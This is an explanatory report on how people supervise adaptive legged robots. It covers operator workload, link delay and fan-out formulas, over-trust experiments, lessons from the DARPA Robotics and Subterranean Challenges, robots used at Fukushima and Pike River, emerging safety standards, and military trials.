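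Burke, Murphy and colleagues report in a journal article on the drill that operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than navigating. This matters for quadrupeds because their walking software mainly helps with moving the robot. An operator who no longer worries about footing still has to work out which room the robot is in and whether the grey shape on the screen is a wall or a collapsed ceiling. Five operators in one drill are too few for a reliable estimate of how operators divide their time, but the drill was far closer to a real rescue than most experiments.

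Burke concludes that searching with a robot is a team task, and a simulator experiment supports this. Eight people drove a remote robot vehicle alone and sixteen worked in pairs. The pairs finished their missions sooner, even though they had to spend time communicating. The drawback is that each robot needs a second operator.

The display also affects what operators know. Eight search-and-rescue specialists each tried an interface built around a map and one built around video. They were more aware of the robot's location and condition with the map, and of its surroundings and activities with the video. A team looking for the way out of a building therefore needs the map on the main screen, while a team looking for a casualty needs the video. Switching between the two would take time that an operator doesn't have when the robot is approaching a trench.

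### Working under delay

In the trench example, the link took 0.3 seconds in each direction. Underground relays or a poor connection can lengthen the delay, and the operator then steers by an old picture. If the round trip takes two seconds, a robot walking at 0.5 metres per second travels a metre between filming an obstacle and receiving a correction, even if the operator responds instantly.

People adapt to delays in remote control by slowing down. In the 1960s, William Ferrell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had people control a remote manipulator through delays of up to about three seconds. They settled into making a small movement, waiting to see the result, and then making another, which kept the manipulator under control.

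An operator who moves a walking robot half a metre at a time spends one second on each move and two seconds waiting for the delayed picture to catch up. Ten metres of corridor then take a minute instead of 20 seconds, not counting time to think. If the delay varies, the operator also can't tell whether the robot has stopped or the picture is late.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, treat delay as similar to neglect because in both cases the robot has to operate without new instructions. The same remedies therefore help with both, such as giving the robot a destination instead of steering it, and having it avoid obstacles by itself. But each remedy also moves decisions from the operator to the software, so the operator gets less practice making them and knows less about why the robot took a particular route.

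### How many robots one person can supervise

Employers save money if one operator can look after several robots. Olsen and Goodrich call the number one operator can look after "fan-out" and estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working acceptably again.

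fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, each robot needs 20 seconds of attention in every 80. This is a quarter of the operator's time, so one person can run four robots. If rubble cuts neglect time to 20 seconds, each robot takes half of the operator's time, and one person can run only two.

The "+1" assumes that a robot keeps working while the operator attends to it, as a car keeps moving while the driver steers. Olsen and Wood use a more general version, which replaces the 1 with the fraction of the interaction during which the robot is active. If a quadruped is stuck and stands still until the operator finds a way out, that fraction is close to zero, and the answers fall from four robots to three on easy ground and from two to one in rubble.

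Both versions use averages, as if the robots took turns needing help. In reality two robots may get stuck within seconds of each other, and an operator can solve only one complex problem at a time. Suppose that neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages (following exponential distributions), and that the operator helps the robots in the order in which they get stuck. Standard queueing theory then gives these results, for an interaction time of 20 seconds:

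| Robots | Neglect time | Operator busy | Time with at least one robot waiting | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 s | 47% | 12% | 5 s |
| 4 | 60 s | 79% | 52% | 21 s |
| 2 | 20 s | 80% | 40% | 10 s |
| 4 | 20 s | 98% | 92% | 41 s |

The formula gives a limit of four robots on easy ground, but more than half the time at least one of them is waiting. When the same four robots reach rubble, on average only one is working without help. Waiting is harmless for a robot in an empty corridor, but a robot leaning on a casualty or blocking an exit needs attention at once.

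Real robots will probably do worse than the table indicates, because its figures are based on robots getting into trouble independently. Robots on the same site are exposed to the same dust and often use the same radio relay, so one event can leave all of them needing help at the same time.

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

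With the 21-second wait from the table, the result for easy ground falls from 4 vehicles to about 2.5. Their waiting time also includes the time before the operator notices that a robot needs help, which the table leaves out. They add that the result is an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a person can actually manage.

They studied these waits with a simulator in which one person supervised four highly automated aircraft on a mission against air defences. The operator monitored progress, changed plans when something unexpected happened and sometimes armed and fired weapons. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of robots one person could supervise by up to 67%. The largest part of the reduction came from operators not realising that an aircraft needed them. The predicted number still fell by 36% under management by exception, a human-on-the-loop arrangement in which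 the software goes ahead unless a person objects.

These percentages come from simulated aircraft and may not apply to quadrupeds. The more general finding that lapses of awareness do more harm than queues agrees with Bainbridge's argument about monitoring. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Three of the four rows in the table exceed that level.

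Neglect time is hard to measure, too. Olsen and Wood first measured how long a simulated robot could run by itself before it stopped making progress. Users left robots alone for far less time than that, partly because they saw dead ends coming and redirected the robot early. They also didn't trust the robots to sort out small problems, so they gave them shorter tasks. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can raise neglect time by slowing the robot down, which makes the formula's result look better even though the robot does less work.

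Neglect time is defined by how well the robot is doing its task, which can be misleading about safety. The quadruped walking towards the trench, for example, makes good progress until it falls in. If neglect time meant the time until the robot could come to harm, it would be four seconds from the moment the dust covers the camera. With an interaction time of 20 seconds, the formula then gives 1.2 robots per operator. That is still too high for this operator, who needs more than four seconds to respond even with nothing else to do.

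Questions from the robot also reduce neglect time. A language-model planner that asks a person about nearly every ambiguous order, as GPT-4o did in the SafeGate tests, is safer when one operator supervises one robot. But an operator supervising four robots could spend much of the mission answering questions, and might start approving the robots' proposals without reading them.

### Following a machine that has just been wrong

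Noticing a problem does not help if the person then defers to the machine. Over-trust means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. Automation bias is the closely related tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it.

Paul Robinette of the Georgia Institute of Technology led the best-known experiment on over-trust in robots, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, according to Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016). The volunteers believed they only had to follow a robot to a conference room, fill in a survey and read an article.

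According to GTRI, the university's research institute, a hidden researcher steered the robot, which was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot directed them to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building rather than the marked door they had entered through.

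All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. The remaining volunteers took part in small follow-up tests. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. In the Christian Science Monitor article *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette said his group had expected only some people to trust the robot.

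Although all 26 volunteers followed the robot, as many as 11% of similar people might refuse to. A bigger limitation is that the volunteers were visitors in a university building and may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe. They were also being guided by a robot, not supervising one, so the result applies more to bystanders and casualties than to operators. A trapped person, for example, might follow a rescue quadruped through a door without asking whether anyone had checked the room behind it.

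A robot's recent behaviour may affect people's trust more than its record does. According to Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), participants began to question the robot only when it made mistakes during the emergency. An operator who judges this way would be least suspicious of a robot that had walked well all morning and was about to make its first mistake.

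Studying how people rely on advice comes closer to what a supervisor does. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security setting. In some conditions, the advice came from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the system. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how the system was described.

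This survey experiment tested members of the public, who faced no consequences for a wrong answer, so it can't show how often a soldier would accept a mistaken identification before approving weapon fire. It also compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it doesn't show how training would change any one person. Still, a short introductory course may leave operators at the level of knowledge where over-reliance was greatest, which is a reason to test them after training.

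People can also rely on machines too little. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be there on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She also describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. An operator who constantly overrides a quadruped's obstacle avoidance would have the same problem.

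### What changes to the interface can do

The simplest improvement would be to show the operator what the robot's software already calculates, such as estimated load and joint range, or whether PROOF's camera gate has closed. A display that reported "right front leg at 30% of normal range" or "walking without camera" would make a hidden adaptation visible. The idea follows from Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously, but it needs testing with operators.

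Alarms also have limits. Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm system isn't working. PROOF's gate, for example, sometimes stays open when the image is bad, and an operator who is used to getting the message would probably take its absence to mean that the camera is fine. Frequent false alarms, like those from the humanoid's stopping monitor, are also a problem, because few people would keep responding to them for a whole shift.

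Software could also direct the attention of an operator who supervises several robots. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (2011), Crandall, Cummings and colleagues propose computing which robot an operator should attend to, since neglecting an urgent one can be catastrophic. Experimental evidence for such guidance is mixed. In *Teamwork in controlling multiple robots* (2012), 48 people worked in pairs to control a group of search robots. When someone spent too long on one robot, the software either suggested or forced a switch to another. Overall, this neither improved nor worsened performance.

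Suggestions shortened the average task time in teams where each operator had their own robots. Sharing all the robots lowered the two operators' reported workload but made them talk more. The suggestions used a simple time limit, but an operator may be right to spend a long time on one robot when it is in the worst trouble. A system that ranked robots by danger might do better, but it would have to recognise the danger.

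Making a robot communicate more doesn't always help. One experiment in a simulated rescue compared a robot that people used as a tool with versions that behaved increasingly like a teammate. Teams seemed to do best with the tool. The more teammate-like robots increased people's mental workload and made them less inclined to share information with each other, which is a serious drawback if operators depend on colleagues for situation awareness.

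Explanations carry a similar risk. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, placed people in a simulated emergency where a guide robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated characters went another. People followed the robot more often when it explained its directions. That helps when the robot is right, but greater compliance is a poor measure of how good an interface is. A better test would mix correct and incorrect directions and count how often people told them apart. Robinette proposes that robots tell people when not to trust them, which requires a robot to recognise its own errors.

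Practice may help operators more than any display. Bainbridge suggests letting them control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or use a simulator where that isn't possible. A quadruped's operator could steer part of each routine patrol, and practise stopping the robot on stairs and guiding it home when the video freezes. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

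### From volunteers to trained crews

A trained crew should perform better than these volunteers because it would know the robot and the building, and its members would have agreed in advance who watches the screen. A firefighter who has studied the exits is less likely than a student to follow a robot into a dark room. Training should also speed up the understanding and deciding steps, which took more than half the time at the trench.

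Other differences could make a real crew perform worse than the volunteers in an experiment. Most experiments are too short to create the complacency that comes from months of faultless patrols. Volunteers who know they are in an experiment may also watch more closely than people in the fifth hour of a night shift. Fear, protective clothing, noise and concern for a colleague are mostly missing from a simulator, and an ethics committee would rightly refuse to let researchers add real danger.

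The experiments are therefore better evidence about mechanisms than about rates. Training can't eliminate a queue, because a person still solves one difficult problem at a time, and motivation can't keep someone watching an uneventful screen attentively for hours. These limits should apply to a rescue team as much as to students. But figures such as 36% or 26 out of 26 are specific to the people and tasks that produced them, and none of these experiments put a person in charge of an adaptive quadruped in a hazardous environment.

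An employer could get closer by secretly blocking a camera or delaying the video while its own crews do a routine exercise at a safe site, then recording how long the operator takes to notice and what happens next. Bainbridge warns against making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The employer's tests should therefore be rare, and the crew should know that they are possible. Even a few dozen tests would let the employer measure how quickly its own operators notice a problem when using their usual robot and screens.

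## Field trials and work at nuclear, underground and disaster sites

Robot competitions come fairly close to testing a trained crew under realistic pressure. The operators have practised for months, the course is new to them, and they lose points, and sometimes the robot, if they make a mistake. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran two large competitions that deliberately made it hard for operators to communicate with their robots.

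### Eight tasks over a poor link

DARPA set up the Robotics Challenge in response to the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. At the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015, 23 teams each had an hour per run to complete eight tasks with a robot. The robot had to drive a car, climb out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, complete a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs. Several teams used Atlas, a two-legged hydraulic robot from Boston Dynamics.

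The operators sat in garages hundreds of metres away. According to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), an account by a German team, DARPA degraded the communications during the indoor tasks. One link stayed on throughout but carried only 9,600 bits a second, so a 100-kilobyte photograph would have taken well over a minute to arrive. The team used one channel to send its operators a small amount of data promptly and another to send much more detailed data after a delay.

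Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that 19 teams scored points, 10 earned more than half of the available points, and three completed all eight tasks.

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues write in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. Typically, an operator marked the valve in an image, and the software calculated how to move the arm. The software also planned the footsteps, which the operator could correct. Ackerman and Guizzo thought in *DARPA Robotics Challenge* that there was still too much manual control, because they saw operators choosing each foothold on the rubble. According to The Robot Report, nine people controlled the German robot, which came fourth.

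DARPA wanted supervised autonomy that would let non-experts control a robot over a poor communications link. The finals fell well short of that goal, since even operators with months of practice made serious mistakes.

### Why the robots fell

Atkeson and colleagues asked the teams what had gone wrong and compared their answers with videos. Each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset, in which people had to go onto the course to help the robot. The researchers had entered the contest believing that the robots were the main problem, but came to believe that the operators were. They found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast, but hurrying caused operators to make mistakes.

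The reports were voluntary, so they can't show what share of failures people caused. Many failures also had more than one cause. The robot used by the team from IHMC, a Florida research institute, fell twice on the first day. In one fall, a long step down took the robot's ankle to its limit. In the other, a software bug made the robot treat a foot that was half on a stair as fully on it. A more cautious operator might have prevented the first fall, but probably not the second.

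IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU (a joint team from two US universities) all had bugs that extensive testing on replicas of the course had not revealed. Small physical differences also caused failures. One robot fell after its estimate of the ground height was off by 4 cm, and the winning team had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Atkeson and colleagues doubt that more simulation or formal proofs would have helped much, because the assumptions needed for a proof leave out much of what goes wrong in practice.

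The resets seriously limit what the results show, since nobody could walk into a contaminated reactor building to pick up a robot. Atkeson and colleagues judge that, among the teams that attempted every task, only two had robots that might have survived both days of a real mission. One was CHIMP, a robot with tracks on its limbs, which fell but got up by itself. The other was their own team's robot, the WPI-CMU Atlas. They had an interest in that judgement, but Ackerman and Guizzo confirm that this Atlas was the only top-scoring robot that neither fell nor needed a restart.

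### Freezing first, then asking a person

The WPI-CMU team made its software responsible for noticing an approaching fall, as Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe in *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*. The calculation starts from the capture point, which is roughly where a moving robot would have to put its weight to come to rest. If the centre of mass is at horizontal position c, moves at speed v and is at height z, the capture point is

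c + v√(z/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The team then corrected this for outside forces. A steady horizontal force F on a robot of mass m shifts the point by Fz/(mg).

Suppose a 150 kg robot's centre of mass is 1 metre high and 10 cm in front of its heels, and is drifting backwards at 0.2 metres per second. The capture point is about 6 cm behind the centre of mass, so the robot can still stop without taking a step. If the robot is also pushing off a wall with a force of 100 newtons, the capture point moves back 7 cm, to 3 cm behind the heels, and the robot will fall if it keeps pushing. A warning based on the position of the centre of mass alone would come much later.

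When the corrected point left a safe region, the software stopped the arms but kept the balance controller running. This happened during the second run, when a forearm failed, wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The robot froze, and an operator moved it out of danger. In rehearsal, the software had also stopped the robot when it caught on a door frame. Sometimes the operators noticed a problem themselves. On the first day, they saw a foot land across two cinder blocks, stopped the robot and worked out a recovery.

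This is good evidence for having software make decisions needed within seconds and leaving those that can take minutes to people, although it comes from a single team and only a handful of incidents. The approach also depended on the robot being able to wait. The team's Atlas took one 40 cm step every four seconds, or 0.1 metres per second, partly so that it could pause at any point.

RoboSimian, a four-limbed robot from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, could wait more easily. According to NASA's *RoboMantis Offers to Take Over Dangerous Missions* (2019), it moved one limb at a time and had brakes in its joints, so it could hold a pose at low power until an operator decided what to do. It came fifth, but Atkeson and colleagues note that it skipped the rough terrain and the stairs, so its result doesn't show that this cautious design could have managed them.

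*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) linked better performance to a good balance between the abilities of operator and robot, and to displays that combined data from several sensors and offered different points of view. Better teams probably differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much a display would help by itself.

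### Underground with a single supervisor

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge allowed each team only one person to direct its robots once the robots had entered the course. Teams competed on a mine-like course in 2019, an urban underground course in 2020, and a final course in a converted cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021. Eight teams competed in the final with physical robots. The course had smoke, dark passages, stairs, rails and trapdoors, and Communications of the ACM also reports fog, mud and rock falls.

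In the deciding run, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, mannequins and pockets of gas. A team had 45 attempts and scored a point each time it correctly named an object and located it to within 5 metres.

Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022) report in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* that their own international team, CERBERUS, and the Australian-led team CSIRO Data61 both scored 23 points, each finding little more than half of the objects. CERBERUS won because it had scored its last point earlier. The other teams scored 18, 17, 13, 7, 2 and 2.

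Most teams mixed several kinds of robot, including drones and wheeled or tracked vehicles. Quadrupeds did much better in the final than at the start of the competition. In 2019, only two of eleven teams relied mainly on legged robots, and both did badly. In the final, all of the top six teams used quadrupeds. Team CERBERUS had increased its robots' walking speed from 0.3 to 0.7 metres per second, and none of its four ANYmals fell during the deciding run.

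Staying upright was only part of the job, however, as the record of those four robots shows:

| Robot | Time on the course | Share of that time in operation | Distance | Objects scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal 1 | 57 min | 31% | 240 m | 8 |
| ANYmal 2 | 60 min | 69% | 687 m | 8 |
| ANYmal 3 | 47 min | 34% | 311 m | 1 |
| ANYmal 4 | 50 min | 58% | 500 m | 6 |

Together the robots spent 214 minutes on the course but operated for only about 104. For the rest, they stood still or could not work.

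### What the supervisor did

The CERBERUS supervisor gave each robot an area to explore, and the robot's software chose its route and footsteps. He could cancel a task, send a robot to a particular place or call it back. He also checked each object report from the robots before sending it to DARPA. Tranzatto and colleagues call this supervised autonomy, and describe it as a change from the first event, when the operator told each robot where to go and how to get there.

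The supervisor was soon overloaded. The team had set its carbon dioxide alarm at 1,500 parts per million, half the level DARPA specified, so that the robots would detect leaks from further away. As one robot approached a leak, it sent 30 reports of gas in five minutes, and the supervisor had to review them in order of arrival. He scored no points between minutes 15 and 33. Tranzatto and colleagues treat the backlog as an important cause of that gap, though part of it may have had other causes.

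Switching between robots also took time, because each time he selected one he had to request its map or sensor data and wait up to several seconds for it. Queues and switching delays had also appeared in the laboratory experiments, but this supervisor was practised and his team had spent 86 days on field tests.

His approval didn't guarantee accuracy. CERBERUS used all 45 attempts, and 23 of them scored. This isn't a fair measure of his judgement, because unused attempts were worth nothing at the end, so it made sense to submit doubtful reports. At a real disaster, a false report could send rescuers to the wrong place.

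An ordinary oversight also defeated a drone's autonomous software. The drone was launched to explore the cave section, but it flew up to explore the space above the starting area instead. The team had been unable to mark that space as off limits and had not used an older feature that would have made the drone go through the entrance first. A safety pilot landed it manually, which would have been impossible deeper underground.

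### Two robots behind closed obstacles

Two of the quadrupeds had nearly the same problem, but only one was in radio contact. ANYmal 1, which was out of contact, was walking to a new area when a moving obstacle blocked its way. Its software detected the lack of progress and triggered a command to retrace its steps, but the obstacle also blocked the way back. Only the supervisor could cancel that command. Without a link to the robot, he didn't realise that it was still working but stuck, and it remained there until the end of the run.

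ANYmal 4 also met an obstacle while retracing its steps. It was still in radio contact, so the supervisor cancelled the command and sent it to explore somewhere else.

The comparison involves only two robots, but the mechanism is clear. The designers had allowed only a person to cancel a failed route, though the robot might need to do so while out of contact. Letting ANYmal 1 cancel its own failed route after a few minutes would not have meaningfully reduced human control.

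People could also compensate for some of the software's limits. During a preliminary run, a robot stopped at the top of a long flight of stairs because its laser scanner could not detect the bottom. The supervisor recognised the problem and sent the robot down. In that case, a working link to the supervisor was more useful than another attempt by the same software.

### Does lost contact require full autonomy?

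Frey and colleagues argue for autonomy without a human in the loop because robots can lose radio contact. *ArtPlanner* (2023), a paper on the CERBERUS navigation software, claims only that the limited communications in the Subterranean Challenge required a high level of autonomy, and the trials support this weaker claim much better.

A robot without a link can't get a person's approval for an action at that moment, but it needs to act without approval only if the action can't wait, nobody could have made the decision in advance, and doing nothing would be worse than a likely mistake. Decisions about footsteps routinely meet these conditions, but most of the other decisions in the two competitions did not.

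The CERBERUS supervisor let robots explore out of contact for 5 to 13 minutes before they had to return. He then decided which of their findings to submit. He therefore controlled the one action that used up a limited resource, even though the robots had often been out of contact when they found the objects. Tranzatto and colleagues believe these short trips worked better than long missions would have.

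The team also tried keeping its robots in radio contact. On the first preliminary day, one robot could go beyond radio range, and the team scored 7 points. On the second day, all the robots had to stay within range, and the team still scored 6 points, though it explored less of the course. DARPA had rearranged the course between the two days and the team had changed other settings, so the one-point difference isn't a reliable estimate of the restriction's effect.

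Teams could also extend the radio range. CERBERUS parked a rover, connected by cable, at a junction to relay signals from the other robots. Two of the quadrupeds carried eight small radio relays between them to drop along the way. They dropped only three, partly because the robots managed well enough alone and partly because the supervisor was too busy to decide where to put the rest. Tranzatto and colleagues say that the robots should have been able to choose where to drop the relays themselves. This added autonomy would have given the supervisor more control elsewhere.

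A simple rule can be enough when a link fails unexpectedly. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, the WPI-CMU team lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes at a point where DARPA had promised full communications. Atkeson and colleagues understood that CHIMP's team had lost contact during the driving task, and CHIMP crashed the car. They point out that CHIMP could easily have stopped by itself, which would not have required a general ability to complete the mission.

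The competitions favoured these alternatives in one respect, because a mannequin's condition doesn't worsen during a delay. Suppose a robot finds a leaking valve 200 metres beyond radio range. At 0.7 metres per second, it needs almost five minutes to walk back for permission and the same to return. If the gas will reach a dangerous level in three minutes, permission would come too late. An engineer who had foreseen the leak could have authorised the robot, before it left, to close that particular valve. Competition results can't settle whether a robot should act without permission in an urgent case that nobody foresaw, where its judgement is least tested.

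A robot that loses contact with its operator seems to need autonomy to walk, find a way out, drop relays and return. Acts with serious consequences can usually wait until contact is restored, or stay within permissions that a person granted earlier. At a site where they cannot wait, each such act needs a specific justification beyond poor radio contact.

### Reactors, a mine and a cathedral

Many robots used at real disasters have been much simpler than the machines in these competitions, and people have steered them throughout. The record of these robots is still useful because it includes conditions that organisers leave out of competitions.

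Thick concrete blocks radio signals inside a reactor building, so the tracked robot Quince trailed a communications cable through Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi. Its operators drove it up the stairs to measure radiation. In October 2011, the cable failed as Quince was coming back down, and TEPCO, which runs the plant, had to leave the robot on the third floor. In February 2017, another remotely operated robot got stuck inside Unit 2's containment vessel before it reached the area below the reactor. TEPCO cut its cable and abandoned it too.

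Quince's loss didn't make the work a failure, because it had already brought back readings that people would otherwise have been exposed to radiation to collect. A cable keeps a person in control where radio can't, but it can also end the mission by catching on something. An adaptive robot that could return without its cable might have got out, provided it could still find the route.

A robot sent into New Zealand's Pike River coal mine had even less success. After an explosion on 19 November 2010, gas kept rescuers from going in to look for 29 missing men, all of whom died. Four days after the explosion, the army sent in a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot. It broke down about 550 metres along the access tunnel when water got into it, a failure that better walking software would not have prevented.

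During the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris on 15 April 2019, the danger of collapse made the nave too risky for firefighters, so the Paris fire brigade sent in Colossus, a tracked robot with a water cannon. An operator steered it and aimed the water from a safer position. The building was open enough and the distance short enough for direct control, so the robot did not need to navigate on its own.

Quadrupeds now do more routine work. Frey and colleagues describe inspection as their main use, with ANYmal on offshore oil and gas platforms and Spot in mines and nuclear facilities. On a routine patrol, unlike in an emergency, staff can choose the route, mark obstacles beforehand, install radio equipment and often fetch the robot if it fails. A year of completed patrols shows that a quadruped suits that plant, but not that it would find its way after an explosion there. Frey and colleagues list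 these uses without hours worked, falls or rescues, so the list is evidence of demand for the robots but not of their reliability.

### What product-safety rules cover

Existing safety standards fit these machines poorly. The British standards body BSI describes the gaps in *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, its notice of a proposed international standard. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that must actively balance. The main standards for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites.

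The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover industrial robots that may become unstable when they lose power, including quadrupeds. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early version on which national bodies comment, so its requirements could still change. A planned second part would cover how a customer integrates the robot into a particular workplace. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to *Robotics*, a notice from the German standards body DIN.

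The draft standard does not cover hazards from underground use, potentially explosive atmospheres, nuclear environments or ionising radiation, and the European notice has the same exclusions. A quadruped could therefore meet the finished standard and still need separate evidence that it won't ignite gas in a mine or fail under radiation.

The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. This exclusion suits quadrupeds poorly, because a quadruped places its own feet even under joystick control and can still fall on someone. Taken literally, the wording would exclude a robot that only ever follows a joystick but cover an otherwise identical one that sometimes navigates by itself.

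The European Union's new Machinery Regulation is due to replace the existing directive on 20 January 2027. It includes rules for systems with "self-evolving behaviour". If such a system uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an independent body must assess it, not just the maker.

The regulation also sets requirements for the control systems of self-evolving machines that work with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and area of movement. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker or user must be able to keep those data for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe.

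How these rules apply to a learned walking policy is unclear. A robot that retrains itself at work plainly changes its own behaviour. It is less clear whether a policy whose weights stay fixed after training does so when it reacts differently to different floors. The controller's function also matters, since one that only controls walking may not count as performing a safety function, but one that brings the robot to a safe stop probably would.

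The duty to keep a robot correctable is hardest to meet when the robot is out of radio contact. ANYmal 1 was designed to be correctable, but nobody could reach it. A maker might argue that preset limits and an automatic return keep a robot correctable enough, but a regulator could reasonably want to see what the robot does when its return route is blocked. The regulation also excludes equipment for nuclear installations where compliance could undermine nuclear safety, so a reactor robot may need a separate assessment.

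### Failures per hour of work

An employer deciding whether to send a robot into a tunnel needs to know how often it is likely to fail there. Competition scores and reports of completed jobs alone don't give a failure rate, which requires a record of the hours worked and every failure.

Atkeson and colleagues estimate that their Atlas robot ran for hours or, at most, days between hardware failures. They often operated it with broken parts, and its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. Atlas was an experimental humanoid in 2015, so the estimate is a poor guide to the reliability of a commercial quadruped today. Still, no one could have inferred this failure rate from the team's two runs without a fall.

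The CERBERUS result looks much better, with no falls by four quadrupeds in the winning run. But the robots operated for only about 1.7 hours in total. If falls happen at random at a constant rate, a fall-free record of that length is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as one fall every 35 minutes. The true rate was probably far lower, but the run was too short to establish that.

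One robot in the same run got stuck and never returned to use. With only one loss in 1.7 hours, the true rate could be anything from one every 19 minutes to one every 68 hours. A mine operator would find the robot useless at the first rate and fairly good at the second. DARPA had also placed the obstacles deliberately, so neither rate would apply directly to a mine.

Published accounts of successes also leave out other failures. In its acknowledgements, the CERBERUS team jokes that its robots came through the DARPA events unharmed, but hints that they were damaged in the earlier field tests. A log of those 86 days of testing would be better evidence of reliability than the prize-winning hour. It would need to record falls, blocked routes, lost links, wrong reports and rescues by people separately, because each has a different remedy.

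Suppose a customer will accept one fall in every 200 hours of walking. Showing at the same confidence level that a quadruped is at least that reliable would take about 600 hours without a fall, or roughly 350 times the operating time in the CERBERUS run. Ten robots that each walked two hours a day could collect that in a month, but the result would apply only to the floors, weather and routes covered by those walks. Emergencies are too rare and varied for anyone to collect 600 hours in the same way.

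## Legged robots in military use

Armies have tested walking robots for about two decades, but they publish even less than plant operators do about how often the robots fail. Public information comes from official records, independent reporting and makers' statements. Official records are usually enough to confirm that a test or purchase took place, but makers' statements mainly show what the makers want their robots to do.

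### A pack animal that gave away its position

The US military first wanted walking robots to carry equipment. In the 2000s, DARPA funded BigDog, a 109 kg quadruped from Boston Dynamics with hydraulic legs and a two-stroke petrol engine. According to its makers, BigDog carried 154 kg on flat ground, though 50 kg was more typical, and once walked 10 km without stopping. An operator set the speed and direction, and the software placed the feet, as on today's quadrupeds.

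DARPA wanted BigDog's successor, the Legged Squad Support System (LS3), to carry 181 kg for 32 km within 24 hours without refuelling. LS3 could follow a soldier by itself. US Marines took an LS3 on patrol during an exercise in Hawaii in July 2014, and one Marine estimated in an official news story that the robot could cross 70 to 80% of the terrain.

The Marine Corps still dropped LS3. In December 2015, a spokesman for its Warfighting Laboratory told the news site Military.com that the robot was loud enough to give away a patrol's position. The Marines also had trouble working out how to repair it and fit it into a patrol. They tried an early version of Spot, which was quieter but could carry only about 18 kg and had less autonomy. Balance tests would not have predicted this outcome, because walking was not LS3's main problem.

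### Patrol, bomb disposal and reconnaissance

Smaller electric quadrupeds later took on jobs that need little lifting, of which base patrol is the best documented. Official announcements from Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2020 and 2021 described Vision 60 robots patrolling remote parts of the base while staff watched from a control room and could take over the steering. Patrol is fairly forgiving work, much like a routine inspection at an industrial plant. White, in *US special forces testing lethal Q-UGVs*, also mentions an Air Force test in which a Vision 60 prototype was part of a network that combined data from several systems.

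Bomb disposal teams have used tracked robots for decades, and legged robots mainly help with stairs and clutter. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory reported in 2025 that robot dogs in its trials had opened doors, climbed stairs and fired devices that disable bombs. In 2022, the magazine Foreign Policy reported that the US Army planned to give a Spot robot dog to a mine-clearance charity for work in Ukraine.

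According to press reports on a French military exercise in 2021, trainee officers who sent a Spot robot ahead for reconnaissance found that it slowed the operation but helped keep them alive in the mock fighting. The robot also ran out of battery during one exercise.

The evidence that legged robots have been used on the front line in Ukraine is weaker than the publicity suggests. In August 2024, Ukrainian soldiers showed journalists a remotely controlled quadruped called BAD One, from a British supplier. They described using it to look into trenches, buildings and undergrowth that are hard to see from aerial drones. Journalists independently reported the demonstration, but the claims of front-line use came from the soldiers and the supplier, and neither published the number of missions or losses.

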